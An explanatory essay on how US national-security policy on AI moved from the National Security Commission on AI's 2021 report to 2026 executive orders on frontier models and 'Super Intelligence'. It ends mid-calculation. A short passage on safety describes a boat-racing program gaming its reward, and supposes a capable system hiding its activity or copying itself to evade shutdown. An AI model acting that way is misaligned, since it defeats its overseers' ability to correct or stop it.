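# How Washington's AI security agenda moved from the National Security Commission on AI to artificial general intelligence

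## Institutions, documents and technical terms

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or the Commission) was a temporary advisory body that Congress created in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop and use AI for defence and national security. A January 2021 draft of its final report described breakthroughs toward more general, human-like AI as "decades away and in no way guaranteed". On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the reason Trump gave, that the capabilities of the leading systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial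 intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

The two statements were made less than six years apart, but the commissioners were forecasting research, while Trump was choosing a name. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, he gave that name to everything US law already defines as AI. In official correspondence, Super Intelligence now includes both a program that reads handwritten postcodes and a system that can write software for a day without help. The order is therefore poor evidence of how capable AI has become, but better evidence of how much Washington's discussion of AI had changed. In 2021 the Commission wanted the government to hire engineers, field software and stay ahead of China. By 2026 officials were also writing policy for particular kinds of model and for the computing power behind them.

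### Who makes the policy

Under section 1051 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019, the Commission could only make recommendations to the president and Congress. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its fifteen members were technologists, executives, academics and national security professionals, and The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce had selected them. The Commission published an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and its final report in March 2021. NSCAI's *Final Report* came with draft legislation and draft executive orders, which saved congressional offices much of the work of turning its advice into law.

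By then Congress had adopted some of their recommendations through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and is named for the fiscal year it covers. The armed services committees of the House and Senate each draft a version, the two chambers settle their differences, and the president signs or vetoes the result. The act authorises programmes, while separate appropriations acts supply the money. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so members add measures to it that might never pass alone. The fiscal 2019 act created the Commission and, in a separate part, gave the Commerce Department a permanent legal basis for export controls.

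The fiscal 2021 act, which Congress passed over Trump's veto, contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now in the U.S. Code as 15 U.S.C. Chapter 119. It defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives people have set. Trump's 2026 order uses the same definition for "Super Intelligence". Neither this definition nor the older, five-part one that guided the Commission sets a capability threshold. Officials who wanted to treat the most powerful models separately had to create a category for them, and the White House did so twice by executive order.

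An executive order directs executive-branch agencies within the limits of existing law, and a later president can cancel it. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, created the category of the *dual-use foundation model* for large general models that could pose serious security risks. ("Dual-use" is the export-control term for goods with both civilian and military applications.) Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It uses a different category, the "covered frontier model", which Trump gave officials sixty days to define.

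The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted two limits of the June order. Companies decide whether to give the government early access to their models, and agencies have to do the new work with money that Congress had already appropriated. These limits are typical of presidential orders, which can be written in weeks, because only Congress can give a president new money or new powers over private firms.

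National security memoranda are presidential directives to the defence and intelligence agencies, and presidents often classify all or part of them. Trump signed one on AI, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, three days after the June order. He told the agencies to work with industry to give national security staff the most advanced models, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House stated in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), that commanders, directors and agency heads remain accountable for meeting the memorandum's obligations.

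The Commerce Department has more power over companies. Its Bureau of Industry and Security lists goods, software and technology that require a licence for export to certain countries or firms, or for certain uses. It can also require licences for goods that foreign factories make with American technology. In their 2021 draft, the commissioners named export controls as one of several "targeted tools" for protecting critical industries. They also warned against cutting the ties with China that benefit basic research and American companies.

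The same department houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards and guidance but cannot punish anyone who ignores them. NIST's centre for testing AI models began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre depends on AI companies' cooperation. The Congressional Research Service describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements had no provision for telling the public about the tests. In November 2026 the centre was seeking comments on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, for instance in planning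 an attack.

It is not entirely clear who directs the centre. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report by the news site The Information that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials, the science adviser and the national cyber director, to manage it jointly. Three of the centre's senior staff were to move to the White House. The commissioners had used similar reasoning in 2021, when they argued that no single department could lead on AI because it cut across security, economic and technology policy. Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", a task force he announced in October 2026, is another attempt at central coordination. The director of national intelligence leads it, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer is a member, according to the Associated Press in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

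The Pentagon is mainly a customer for AI. Its AI offices work on *adoption*, which means getting existing AI tools bought, tested and used inside military organisations. The intelligence agencies use the word in the same sense. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center took on this job in 2018, and in 2022 the department merged it into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Buying a tool is often easier than *integration*, which means fitting the tool into existing data flows, decision procedures and old equipment. The commissioners observed that people had historically underestimated this work.

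The two organisations outside government that matter most to this history are RAND and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). RAND, founded in 1948, is a non-profit research institute that does much of its work under federal contract. Schmidt founded SCSP, a private body, in 2021 to continue the Commission's work. Neither can issue rules, but both publish proposals, brief officials and employ people who have served in government or will do so later. The Commission was a federal advisory committee, and it streamed five public plenary sessions, answered more than two dozen freedom-of-information requests and released over 2,500 pages of material. As a private organisation, SCSP does not have to do any of this, so the record of how it arrived at its advice is thinner.

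### From labelled data to foundation models

When the Commission wrote, most AI in practical use had learned a single job from labelled examples. If an air force wants software that finds vehicles in drone footage, people first mark the vehicles in many thousands of images. A model, which is a very long list of adjustable numbers, guesses where the vehicles are in each image. The training program compares the guess with the human marks and shifts every number slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the model can find vehicles but do nothing else, so software for transcribing radio traffic needs new labels and a new round of training.

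A footnote in NSCAI's *Final Report* describes AI systems as limited to narrow tasks, bad at generalising even to related problems and dependent on large amounts of labelled data. The Commission's priorities make sense given those limits. It described AI as a "stack" of talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration, and called talent the most essential because people create and manage the rest.

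A *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. Large language models, the best-known kind, learn by predicting what comes next in a passage of text. This training needs no labels because the text already contains the right answer. Developers can therefore train on a large share of everything people have written, whereas a labelled data set grows only as fast as someone can pay annotators. A model must learn a good deal about medical papers, court rulings and computer code to predict all of them well. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, so the same model can translate, summarise or program on request.

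The abilities of such models grow with *compute*, the computing power used to train or run them. For training, compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, and a common estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion such numbers and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Earlier that year OpenAI researchers had reported a regularity: as compute grew, the error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve, by about a tenth for every tenfold increase in compute. A company could now estimate what a larger computer would buy before paying for it. The curve is no guide to which abilities will appear when, since predicting text a little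 better is a different thing from, say, finding a flaw in a bank's software.

The commissioners knew about GPT-3 but did not treat the general-purpose language model as a new kind of object that might need its own policy. They cited the GPT-3 paper as an example of progress that few had predicted five years before. In the draft's table of current applications, text and code generation fill one of six rows, under natural language understanding, and livestock monitoring is the example for computer vision two rows below. The commissioners also noted that the cost of computing power was making it harder for universities and small companies to compete at the cutting edge.

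Advanced chips are physical goods made in a small number of factories, so a government can count them and withhold them, which it can hardly do with ideas. A finished model is much harder to hold on to, because it consists of *model weights*, the learned numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training. No one specifies in advance everything a foundation model will be able to do, so developers and governments find out by testing. They worry most about *frontier models*, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. That level changes quickly, so a legal definition tied to a fixed amount of compute or a fixed test score can go out of date within a few years.

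### General AI, superintelligence and control

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Official definitions vary, so how bold a five-year forecast of AGI is depends on whether the definition used requires physical work, original science or only competent office work. *Superintelligence*, in research usage, is AI that far exceeds the best human minds. As Giella notes, the industry typically writes it as one word, while the federal label is two capitalised words, "Super Intelligence". An agency may use that label for a system that doesn't meet the research definition, such as a chatbot.

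*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The Congressional Research Service puts alignment under "AI safety" and the protection of AI from outside threats, such as cyberattacks, under "AI security". It describes an apparent shift from safety to security between Biden's 2023 order and Trump's June 2026 order. That is a fair description of emphasis, but the two categories overlap. Trump's June memorandum on national security, for example, includes a demand about alignment when it calls for "steerable" and "controllable" systems.

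### Five questions for comparing the periods

Because the vocabulary is shifting so much, readers can easily mistake new wording for new policy. Five questions help distinguish the two.

1. *What do officials fear?* In the 2021 draft it was above all China. The commissioners expected a few companies to end up as the dominant digital platforms, and if those were Chinese, Beijing could collect foreigners' data and extend its system of control abroad. Executive Order 14409 is mostly about cyberattacks that use AI, whoever carries them out.

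2. *Which lever do they prefer?* They can train and recruit people, buy software, restrict chips, test models or pass binding rules on developers. Most documents mention several of these. Money, deadlines and legal force are a better guide to the real preference than the order of the chapters.

3. *Which actors matter?* The Commission addressed itself to the president, Congress and the departments. Once a handful of companies had built the leading models, the government needed their cooperation even to learn what the models could do.

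4. *How far off do they think general AI is?* Officials seldom give a date. The Commission's "decades away" is unusually plain, and for other periods the evidence is often indirect, such as whether Congress asks anyone to prepare for AGI at all.

5. *Can AI itself be the danger?* An adversary may use AI as a weapon, and a system may fail because its makers tested it badly. Neither case requires anyone to believe that a working system could pursue aims its operators never gave it and resist correction. Officials who do take that possibility seriously have to worry about American models as well as Chinese ones, and getting ahead of China does not remove the problem.

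## The Commission's programme of adoption, talent and competition, 2018–2021

Congress set much of the Commission's outlook in the mandate. Section 1051 directed the members to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for national security and defence, so their job was to advise on how to advance AI, not whether to. The nine topics Congress listed included competitiveness, research investment and the workforce, along with ethics and the risks of military use. A tenth item, in a copy of the list that NSCAI (2020) released under the freedom-of-information law, let the commissioners consider anything else relevant to the common defence.

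### Members and methods

Six congressional committees filled two seats each, the secretary of defense filled two more and the secretary of commerce filled one. Where NSCAI names both nominators for a committee, one was a Republican and the other a Democrat. On the House Armed Services Committee, for example, the Republican chairman, Mac Thornberry, picked Schmidt, and the senior Democrat, Adam Smith, picked Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research labs, according to FedScoop's *Alphabet, Microsoft leaders named to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Other committees chose Safra Catz, who ran the software company Oracle, and Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud-computing business. The vice chair, Robert Work, had set up Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to use software to find and track objects in drone video, while he was deputy secretary of defense. The other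 members came mostly from universities, research laboratories and investment firms, and no civil-liberties or arms-control group had a seat.

The Commission began work in March 2019 with a staff of about 20, and agencies lent it civilian and military personnel. It was due to close in October 2020, but Congress extended it by a year.

NSCAI's *Interim Report*, published in November 2019, set out seven principles and 27 preliminary judgments. It did not estimate costs or propose reorganising departments, because the commissioners did not think they were ready to do so. It divided the work into five "lines of effort": research funding, military and intelligence uses, talent, protection of American technology, and cooperation with allies. It focused on the "narrow" AI systems that already existed and set aside artificial general intelligence.

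From March 2020 the commissioners issued recommendations every quarter. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explained that holding ideas back for a year would waste the budget and legislative cycles in between. The first batch appeared shortly after the president's budget request and came with draft legislation. The commissioners asked Congress to double funding for non-defence AI research to $2 billion in fiscal 2021, and asked the Pentagon to have the head of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the secretary. They also wanted an AI course for the personnel officers who screened technical applicants. They sent their recommendations on foreign threats to Congress and the executive branch in a classified annex. In October 2020, NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) added 66 more proposals. Because of this schedule, Congress could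 write some of the Commission's ideas into the fiscal 2021 defence act before the final report existed.

The commissioners approved that report unanimously on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report has sixteen chapters and 756 pages, including appendices and plans for individual agencies. On 12 March, four commissioners presented it to a joint hearing of two House subcommittees. In their *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) said they spoke for the full commission.

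### Why talent came first

The Commission organised its thinking around the "AI stack", which one of its members, Andrew Moore, a former dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, had published with colleagues in 2018. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* cites their paper. The stack has six layers, and a working system needs all of them. In a system that predicts which of an air force's engines will fail, *talent* is the people who choose the problem and build the system. The *data* are sensor readings from engines that did and did not fail, and the *hardware* stores and processes them. An *algorithm* finds the pattern that comes before a failure. The *application* shows a mechanic a warning, and *integration* connects the warning to the maintenance schedule and the system for ordering parts.

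The commissioners said they ranked talent highest because people create and manage the other layers. That reason justifies the ranking only if the other ingredients are also fairly easy to get. A country that has run out of chips, for example, can't solve the problem by hiring a few engineers.

The commissioners believed that the technology behind most uses of AI was easy to obtain. In 2019 they wrote that AI "is not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project". The algorithms were public, and open development tools were spreading quickly. By 2021 they also considered the necessary computing power "widely available" to technical and non-technical users. They doubted that China's larger stock of data would help it much. Records of Chinese consumers' purchases are excellent for predicting what those consumers will buy, but may be of little use for anything else. The commissioners also expected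 better algorithms and artificially generated data to reduce the need for large collections.

If every serious competitor can get the algorithms, computers and enough data, the advantage goes to whoever puts them to use first. From this, NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* concludes that talent will decide the contest, which "will not be won by the side with the best technology".

The Commission's best evidence came from inside the government. Officials in the armed services, laboratories and intelligence agencies said that purchasing rules and procedures were holding AI back, and that technical obstacles rarely were. In one example the Commission gave, an application took two weeks to develop, but approval to share the necessary data could take more than six months, and approval to run the application on an existing network another six months to a year. Software updates could take several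 months more. Doubling the speed of development would therefore save only one week in a process lasting more than a year. The Pentagon had more than 600 AI projects by one estimate, but it was struggling to turn experiments into established programmes with their own budgets.

This is evidence that procedure, rather than a lack of skill, was the bottleneck, but the commissioners thought each problem made the other worse. Agencies already had most of the legal powers they needed to hire AI experts, but cautious personnel offices did not use those powers. Pay was a smaller obstacle to recruitment than the belief, often correct, that technologists in government could not do meaningful work with modern tools. Without technical staff of its own, an agency could not judge what contractors were selling it. The commissioners therefore rejected the view that the government should manage projects and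 data and leave all development to outsiders.

The second premise was weaker at the leading edge of research. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work worried that only a few large companies and powerful states would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs, because the need for computing power and data was "soaring". They also noted that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. The commissioners addressed this scarcity through separate proposals on research funding and manufacturing, and left talent at the top of the stack.

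### What the commissioners asked for

NSCAI's central goal was for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. It described readiness in terms of the organisations and did not specify how capable the AI had to be. The armed forces would need shared digital infrastructure, staff who understood software, and faster procurement and budgeting. They would also need performance goals, new ideas about how to fight, and a willingness to give up weapons that did not suit AI-enabled war. The commissioners expected intelligence work to benefit from AI more than any other national security mission. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the commission also wanted the Pentagon's annual AI research budget to reach $8 billion by 2025.

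They called the shortage of technical staff the greatest obstacle to meeting the deadline, and proposed three new institutions to end it:

- A Digital Corps in each of the main agencies would manage technologists' careers separately, as the Army's Medical Corps does for doctors.
- A civilian National Reserve Digital Corps would let people with jobs in industry or universities work for the government for at least 38 days a year.
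- A United States Digital Service Academy would be an accredited university on the model of the military academies, with both public and private money.

Federal News Network reported that students at the academy would spend four years on a degree, with internships in agencies and technology companies, and would then owe five years of civilian federal service. Even if Congress had founded the academy at once, it could not have produced graduates much before the 2025 deadline. It makes more sense as preparation for the 2030s, while the reserve corps makes more sense as the quicker remedy.

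The commissioners proposed a second National Defense Education Act. Congress passed the first in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The funding table in NSCAI's *Appendix E* lists a single appropriation of $8.2 billion for the new act.

Schooling takes years, so the commissioners also turned to immigration. They wanted to double the number of employment-based green cards (permits for permanent residence) and to give one to every foreign student who earned a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an accredited American university. They also proposed new visas for entrepreneurs and for specialists in emerging technologies, with the National Science Foundation updating the list of qualifying fields every three years. The commissioners had noted in 2019 that around 80 percent of foreign students who earned computer science doctorates in the United States stayed.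 But visa reform might have kept some of the foreign AI graduates who left, about 60 percent of whom said immigration problems had mattered to their decision (Zwetsloot 2021).

To run this programme, the commissioners proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House under the vice president. They compared it to the National Security Council, created after the Second World War. The new council would write a single technology strategy and settle conflicts between security, economic and scientific aims.

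Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion they wanted for federal AI research "a modest down payment" and expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions in the coming years. They cited as a precedent the $10 billion that President Eisenhower and Congress committed to the interstate highways in 1956, which they put at $96 billion in 2021 money. The $40 billion is probably a yearly rate rather than a total over several years, because it equals the sum of two annual targets, $8 billion for the Pentagon and $32 billion for non-defence research by 2026. The non-defence target was about 33 times what the White House had requested for fiscal 2020, and the commissioners planned to reach it by doubling the budget every year. The target for fiscal 2025 was $16 billion, and actual spending was roughly $3.3 billion, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*.

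The commissioners wanted the money partly because federal funding for computer science research had risen by only 12.7 percent over five years, while the number of tenure-track university posts in the field had grown by 118 percent. The National Science Foundation would have had to double its budget for basic AI research just to fund the best-qualified proposals. The commissioners also wanted a national research infrastructure of shared computers and data sets, so that academics could run experiments they could not otherwise afford. Much of the new money would go through a National Technology Foundation with a budget of $20 billion a year by 2026.

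The Commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics and to have several domestic sources of advanced chips. Schmidt and Work put the cost of reviving domestic manufacturing at perhaps $35 billion. They paired the subsidy with export controls on the machines that make advanced chips. About 90 percent of that industry was in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The commissioners insisted that the three countries act together, because if Washington acted alone, American firms would lose business and Chinese buyers would go elsewhere.

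### How far the consensus went

Schmidt and Work presented the programme as a bipartisan consensus, and a good deal of evidence supports this on general aims. The Trump administration had proposed doubling non-defence AI research by 2022. Yll Bajraktari, in *Letter from the Executive Director*, reported that nearly everyone the Commission dealt with agreed that AI was enormously powerful, that the country urgently needed to invest more in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use. Few people in Washington would object to these points, which leave open who should pay, who should give something up and what the military should not do.

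Expert opinion in Washington was also favourable, though not very independent of the Commission. *Artificial Intel* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, found "a lot to like" in the Commission's 2019 report. Commissioner Robert Work had once led that think tank. Another commissioner, Jason Matheny, had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an approving account of the immigration proposals.

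Agreement was weaker on immigration. Zwetsloot saw a "budding bipartisan consensus" that reform was a matter of national security, but observed in late 2021 that nobody had yet acted on it. The disagreement was partly about China. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, wanted to keep Chinese students out of American science and technology courses. The commissioners answered that this would help Beijing, because the Chinese Communist Party feared a brain drain and each researcher who settled in America was a loss to China. CSET's *AI Commission Immigrants Key to Americas Tech Competitiveness* quotes Schmidt telling Congress that Chinese researchers were the most frequent authors of the key AI papers. To reduce the risk of technology theft, the commissioners preferred targeted measures, such as closer vetting of applicants with ties to the Chinese military.

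Other critics thought the Commission too preoccupied with China. Inside Defense noted that the final report approached most of its findings "through the lens of competition with China". Companies and universities had told the commissioners that American research depended on Chinese talent, laboratories and markets. Some technologists and ethicists went further and urged the United States to slow down or give up military AI, because they feared accidents, unstable crises and immoral weapons. An arms race could lead each side to field systems before they are ready because the other might do so first. The commissioners' own 2019 list of threats included nations that lower their safety standards and adopt AI too early.

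The commissioners replied that delay also harmed people. Reliable AI could protect soldiers and make attacks more precise, so they saw "an ethical imperative" to field it sooner. They also denied that the country had to choose between cooperating with China and cutting all ties, and they proposed formal talks with Beijing about AI and crisis stability. Their reply holds for well-tested systems, but it does much less to answer the original worry that competition would shorten testing. The commissioners did ask for more money and staff for testing, but they also set a four-year deadline and warned that America could lose its military-technical advantage within a decade.

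The dispute was sharpest over autonomous weapons. In 2019 the commissioners postponed judgment until they had heard from several sides. In 2021, in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, they declined to support a global ban. They argued that properly designed and tested weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander had authorised their use. They believed the Pentagon's existing reviews could ensure this, but saw little evidence that rivals had equally rigorous procedures. They also considered arms control for AI-enabled weapons "technically unverifiable" for the time being.

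The difficulty of verification cannot have been the commissioners' only reason for opposing a ban on autonomous weapons. In the same chapter they urged Russia and China to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They admitted that no one could verify this promise either, but thought it might still reassure all three countries. The nuclear pledge would have committed the United States to something it already did, while a ban on autonomous weapons would have required it to give up capabilities that the commissioners valued. They conceded that unchecked use of such weapons could cause unintended escalation. To reduce that risk, they recommended the nuclear pledge, talks with rivals, international standards for testing, and research on verification. They also wanted research on ways to keep the weapons from spreading.

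The members' business interests raised a different kind of doubt. Inside Defense's *Former Google CEO selected to lead National Security Commission on AI* reported that Schmidt was still a technical adviser to Google's parent company, Alphabet, when he became chairman. Inside Defense also reported that Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist, sat on technical advisory boards at both Google and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. When Catz and Jassy were appointed, their companies were competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The commission then advised the government to buy more commercial AI, ease its purchasing rules for technology firms and pay for shared cloud computing.

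The commissioners generally answered that they needed people from industry. Private firms led the field and outspent the federal government on research, and their executives knew from experience that large institutions could adopt AI. Some of the Commission's advice also ran against suppliers' interests. A government with its own programmers depends less on contractors, and shared computers for academics would weaken the largest companies' hold on advanced research. This makes the programme hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a cloud company can profit from a general rise in government demand without winning any particular contract.

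Outsiders had trouble judging the matter at first because the Commission met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, sued in September 2019, complaining that the Commission had "operated almost entirely in secret". In December, a judge ruled that the freedom-of-information law applied to the Commission. Government lawyers then argued that it could not also be subject to the separate law that requires federal advisory committees to open their meetings. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2020). The Commission held its first public plenary session on 20 July 2020, seven weeks after the ruling. It later cited its public sessions as a sign of its commitment to transparency, but EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020) credits the court for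 the public's access.

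## What the Commission said about general AI and loss of control

The commissioners' main discussion of general AI is a single paragraph in an introductory chapter on technology, before the sixteen chapters that contain their recommendations. In the January 2021 version, they treated general AI as a distant goal for the country to work toward. By March they had added that it could be dangerous. Elsewhere they wrote at length about AI that breaks down, helps criminals or speeds up a war, and much less about AI that works well but pursues the wrong aim.

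### The paragraph on general AI

NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) discusses general AI in a paragraph headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". It says that people, unlike existing AI, learn without labelled examples, apply skills from one task to another, and reason with a large stock of common sense. It explains that some researchers used the term AGI for the goal of extending AI beyond narrow expertise. Experts disagreed about whether a few specific breakthroughs might produce human-like abilities or AI might become more general gradually, one kind of skill at a time. The Commission thought either path would require significant progress in several areas of research, including new ways of learning and common-sense reasoning.

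The commissioners gave no source for their forecast that breakthroughs were "decades away". The paragraph's only footnote cites two online articles listing companies in the field, as evidence that some organisations were trying to build general AI. Despite their forecast, the commissioners wrote that the United States should "not shy away" from studying and working to create more human-like systems. They predicted an enormous effect on the economy, society and security, but did not say whether the effect on security would be good or bad.

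The commissioners kept the draft paragraph's heading and opening sentence in the final report, but on page 36 they also acknowledged that general AI could be dangerous and called for research on aligning it with human values. This corrected an imbalance in the draft, because if general AI was worth pursuing even though it was decades away, so was research on how to control it.

The Commission therefore gave alignment some attention, but it did not propose a programme for it. The executive summary urged the government to take fifteen actions and did not mention general AI or alignment in any of them. By contrast, the commissioners proposed three new institutions to address the shortage of technical staff.

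The commissioners also had some evidence that AI was becoming more general. In the draft they twice cited OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In a few-shot test, a user types a few worked examples, such as three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word. The model supplies the missing French word without further training. GPT-3 had learned from unlabelled text, and the same model could attempt translation, arithmetic and general-knowledge questions. These were early, unreliable versions of the first two abilities that the commissioners thought AI lacked. Yet in both the draft and the version that NSCAI published in March, they cited GPT-3 two footnotes after describing AI as confined to narrow tasks and dependent on labelled data.

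The Commission treated GPT-3 mainly as progress in handling language, one application of AI among several, and suggested that such progress might lead to instant translation of obscure languages. This was understandable in 2021, because GPT-3 made elementary mistakes and could only produce text. But a system that produces only text can still be general, since people use text to pose and answer almost any kind of problem.

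### Reliability, misuse and escalation

Most of the Commission's safety work concerned reliability, misuse and escalation. Alignment and loss of control are separate problems, and a measure that prevents one kind of harm may not prevent another.

- A *reliability* failure occurs when a system cannot do its job in the conditions it meets. Software that has learned to recognise tanks from summer photographs, for example, may miss them in snow.
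- *Misuse* occurs when a system works and its user intends harm. The commissioners' examples included deepfake software that anyone could download and malware that alters itself.
- *Escalation* can occur even if every machine works as its makers designed it. Two navies' autonomous patrol boats might respond to each other's manoeuvres within seconds and exchange fire before any officer understood what was happening.
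- *Misalignment* had already appeared in a simple experiment. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found that it could score more by circling and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race.
- *Loss of control* was not a danger in that experiment, because OpenAI's researchers could simply turn the game off. A more capable system might work out that its operators could end its scoring this way, and hide what it was doing or copy itself to another computer.

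In 2021, the Commission's two main chapters on safety dealt with more familiar dangers than AI evading human control. The White House included that danger in a legal definition in 2023.

Chapter 7 of NSCAI's *The Final Report* is mostly about reliability. Its recommendations cover five areas: robust and reliable AI, cooperation between people and machines, testing and evaluation, leadership, and accountability and governance. The commissioners wanted people to have "justified confidence" in AI, which means trusting a system only as far as the evidence supports.

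In the introduction to the draft, the commissioners argued for caution on the practical grounds that if a machine does not work predictably, operators will not use it, organisations will not accept it and the public will not support it. They borrowed a basketball coach's advice to be quick without hurrying.

On this view, the armed forces need AI to be safe because people won't adopt it otherwise. The argument works well for faults that users notice, such as a maintenance program that keeps predicting breakdowns that don't happen. It gives an agency less reason to search for rare or hidden faults, since users may come to trust a system long before it fails.

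Some of the research that the commissioners expected to matter in the next decade was closer to the problem of control. It included work on how much authority people should delegate to machines, on "directability" (a person's ability to steer a machine during a task), and on methods for explaining a model's decisions. The commissioners presented these methods as ways to improve teamwork and trust, but an agency would also need such methods to find out whether a system had learned the wrong aim.

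In chapter 4, NSCAI discussed escalation and proposed a pledge that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The pledge was meant to address a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does something risky because it fears the other will. A country might automate its launch system because it suspects that a rival already has. If each country believed that the others had kept people in charge, the pressure to automate would fall. The commissioners admitted that the pledge would not help if leaders automated for another reason, such as trusting machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order. They still wanted AI to assist with early warning, for instance by checking one sensor's alarm against other sensors.

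The Commission proposed talks with rivals, and the United States already had a suitable forum for them with Russia. China had resisted an equivalent forum for nearly a decade, but Chinese experts had joined several unofficial dialogues on military AI during the previous year. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* says the commissioners also wanted a regular high-level dialogue with China about emerging technology more broadly.

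Human authorisation is a weaker safeguard when machines act very quickly. NSCAI argued in its January draft that AI would cut the time for some decisions from minutes to seconds, and that people could not stop drone swarms or automated cyberattacks without help from machines. A commander can authorise such a defence in advance but can't review each shot. The commissioners therefore faced one version of the control problem, in which people hand over decisions because they are too slow to make them. This can happen even if the machine never resists its operators. The commissioners looked to testing, sound design and human authorisation to manage the risk.

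The Commission's technical proposals had a similar limit. It recommended features that would prevent unauthorised people from using or reprogramming a weapon. These would help if terrorists stole a drone, but not if an authorised operator gave an order and the drone did something else. The Commission also wanted ways to show other countries that a weapon worked as its makers intended, without revealing its secrets. That would require finding out what a system would do outside the test range, which is also a central difficulty in alignment.

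### Advice from outside the Commission

On 30 September 2020, three organisations jointly responded to the Commission's call for public comments: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank; the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit; and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a technical research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), they argued that great-power competition could not be the only concern of American security policy on AI.

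The Commission mentioned misalignment in a passage about complex systems such as electrical grids and nuclear command networks. It said AI could cause such systems to fail by malfunctioning, by interacting unexpectedly with its surroundings, or by having objectives that did not match human goals. It advised agencies to start with uses that reduce risk, such as watching for unusual behaviour and alerting staff. As an example of how a technical accident can threaten a state, a footnote cites Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who blamed the Chernobyl nuclear accident for the collapse of the Soviet Union.

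The three organisations wrote only one sentence about general AI in fifteen pages, arguing that its possible arrival "in coming years or decades" called for particular attention because the risk and uncertainty were so great. The commissioners' draft, written about four months later, left out the "years". The organisations' sentence appears in a recommendation about geopolitical forecasting, where they complained that the National Intelligence Council's long-range forecast had treated AI more as a jobs issue than a security issue. They supported it with an essay in *The Atlantic* by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and cited no technical research. They may have expected a national security commission to take Kissinger more seriously than a computer scientist.

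The Future of Life Institute and its partners were much more specific about testing. In 2019 the commissioners had written that technical hurdles must not become excuses for inaction. The institute and its partners replied that the Pentagon should shorten its tests only in highly unusual circumstances. They also wanted testers to look for unlikely but catastrophic failures, such as a major escalation or mass casualties.

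A system can pass a great many ordinary tests and still have such a fault. Suppose it fails disastrously in one mission out of 10,000. If testers run 1,000 independent missions, the chance that they see no such failure is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90,

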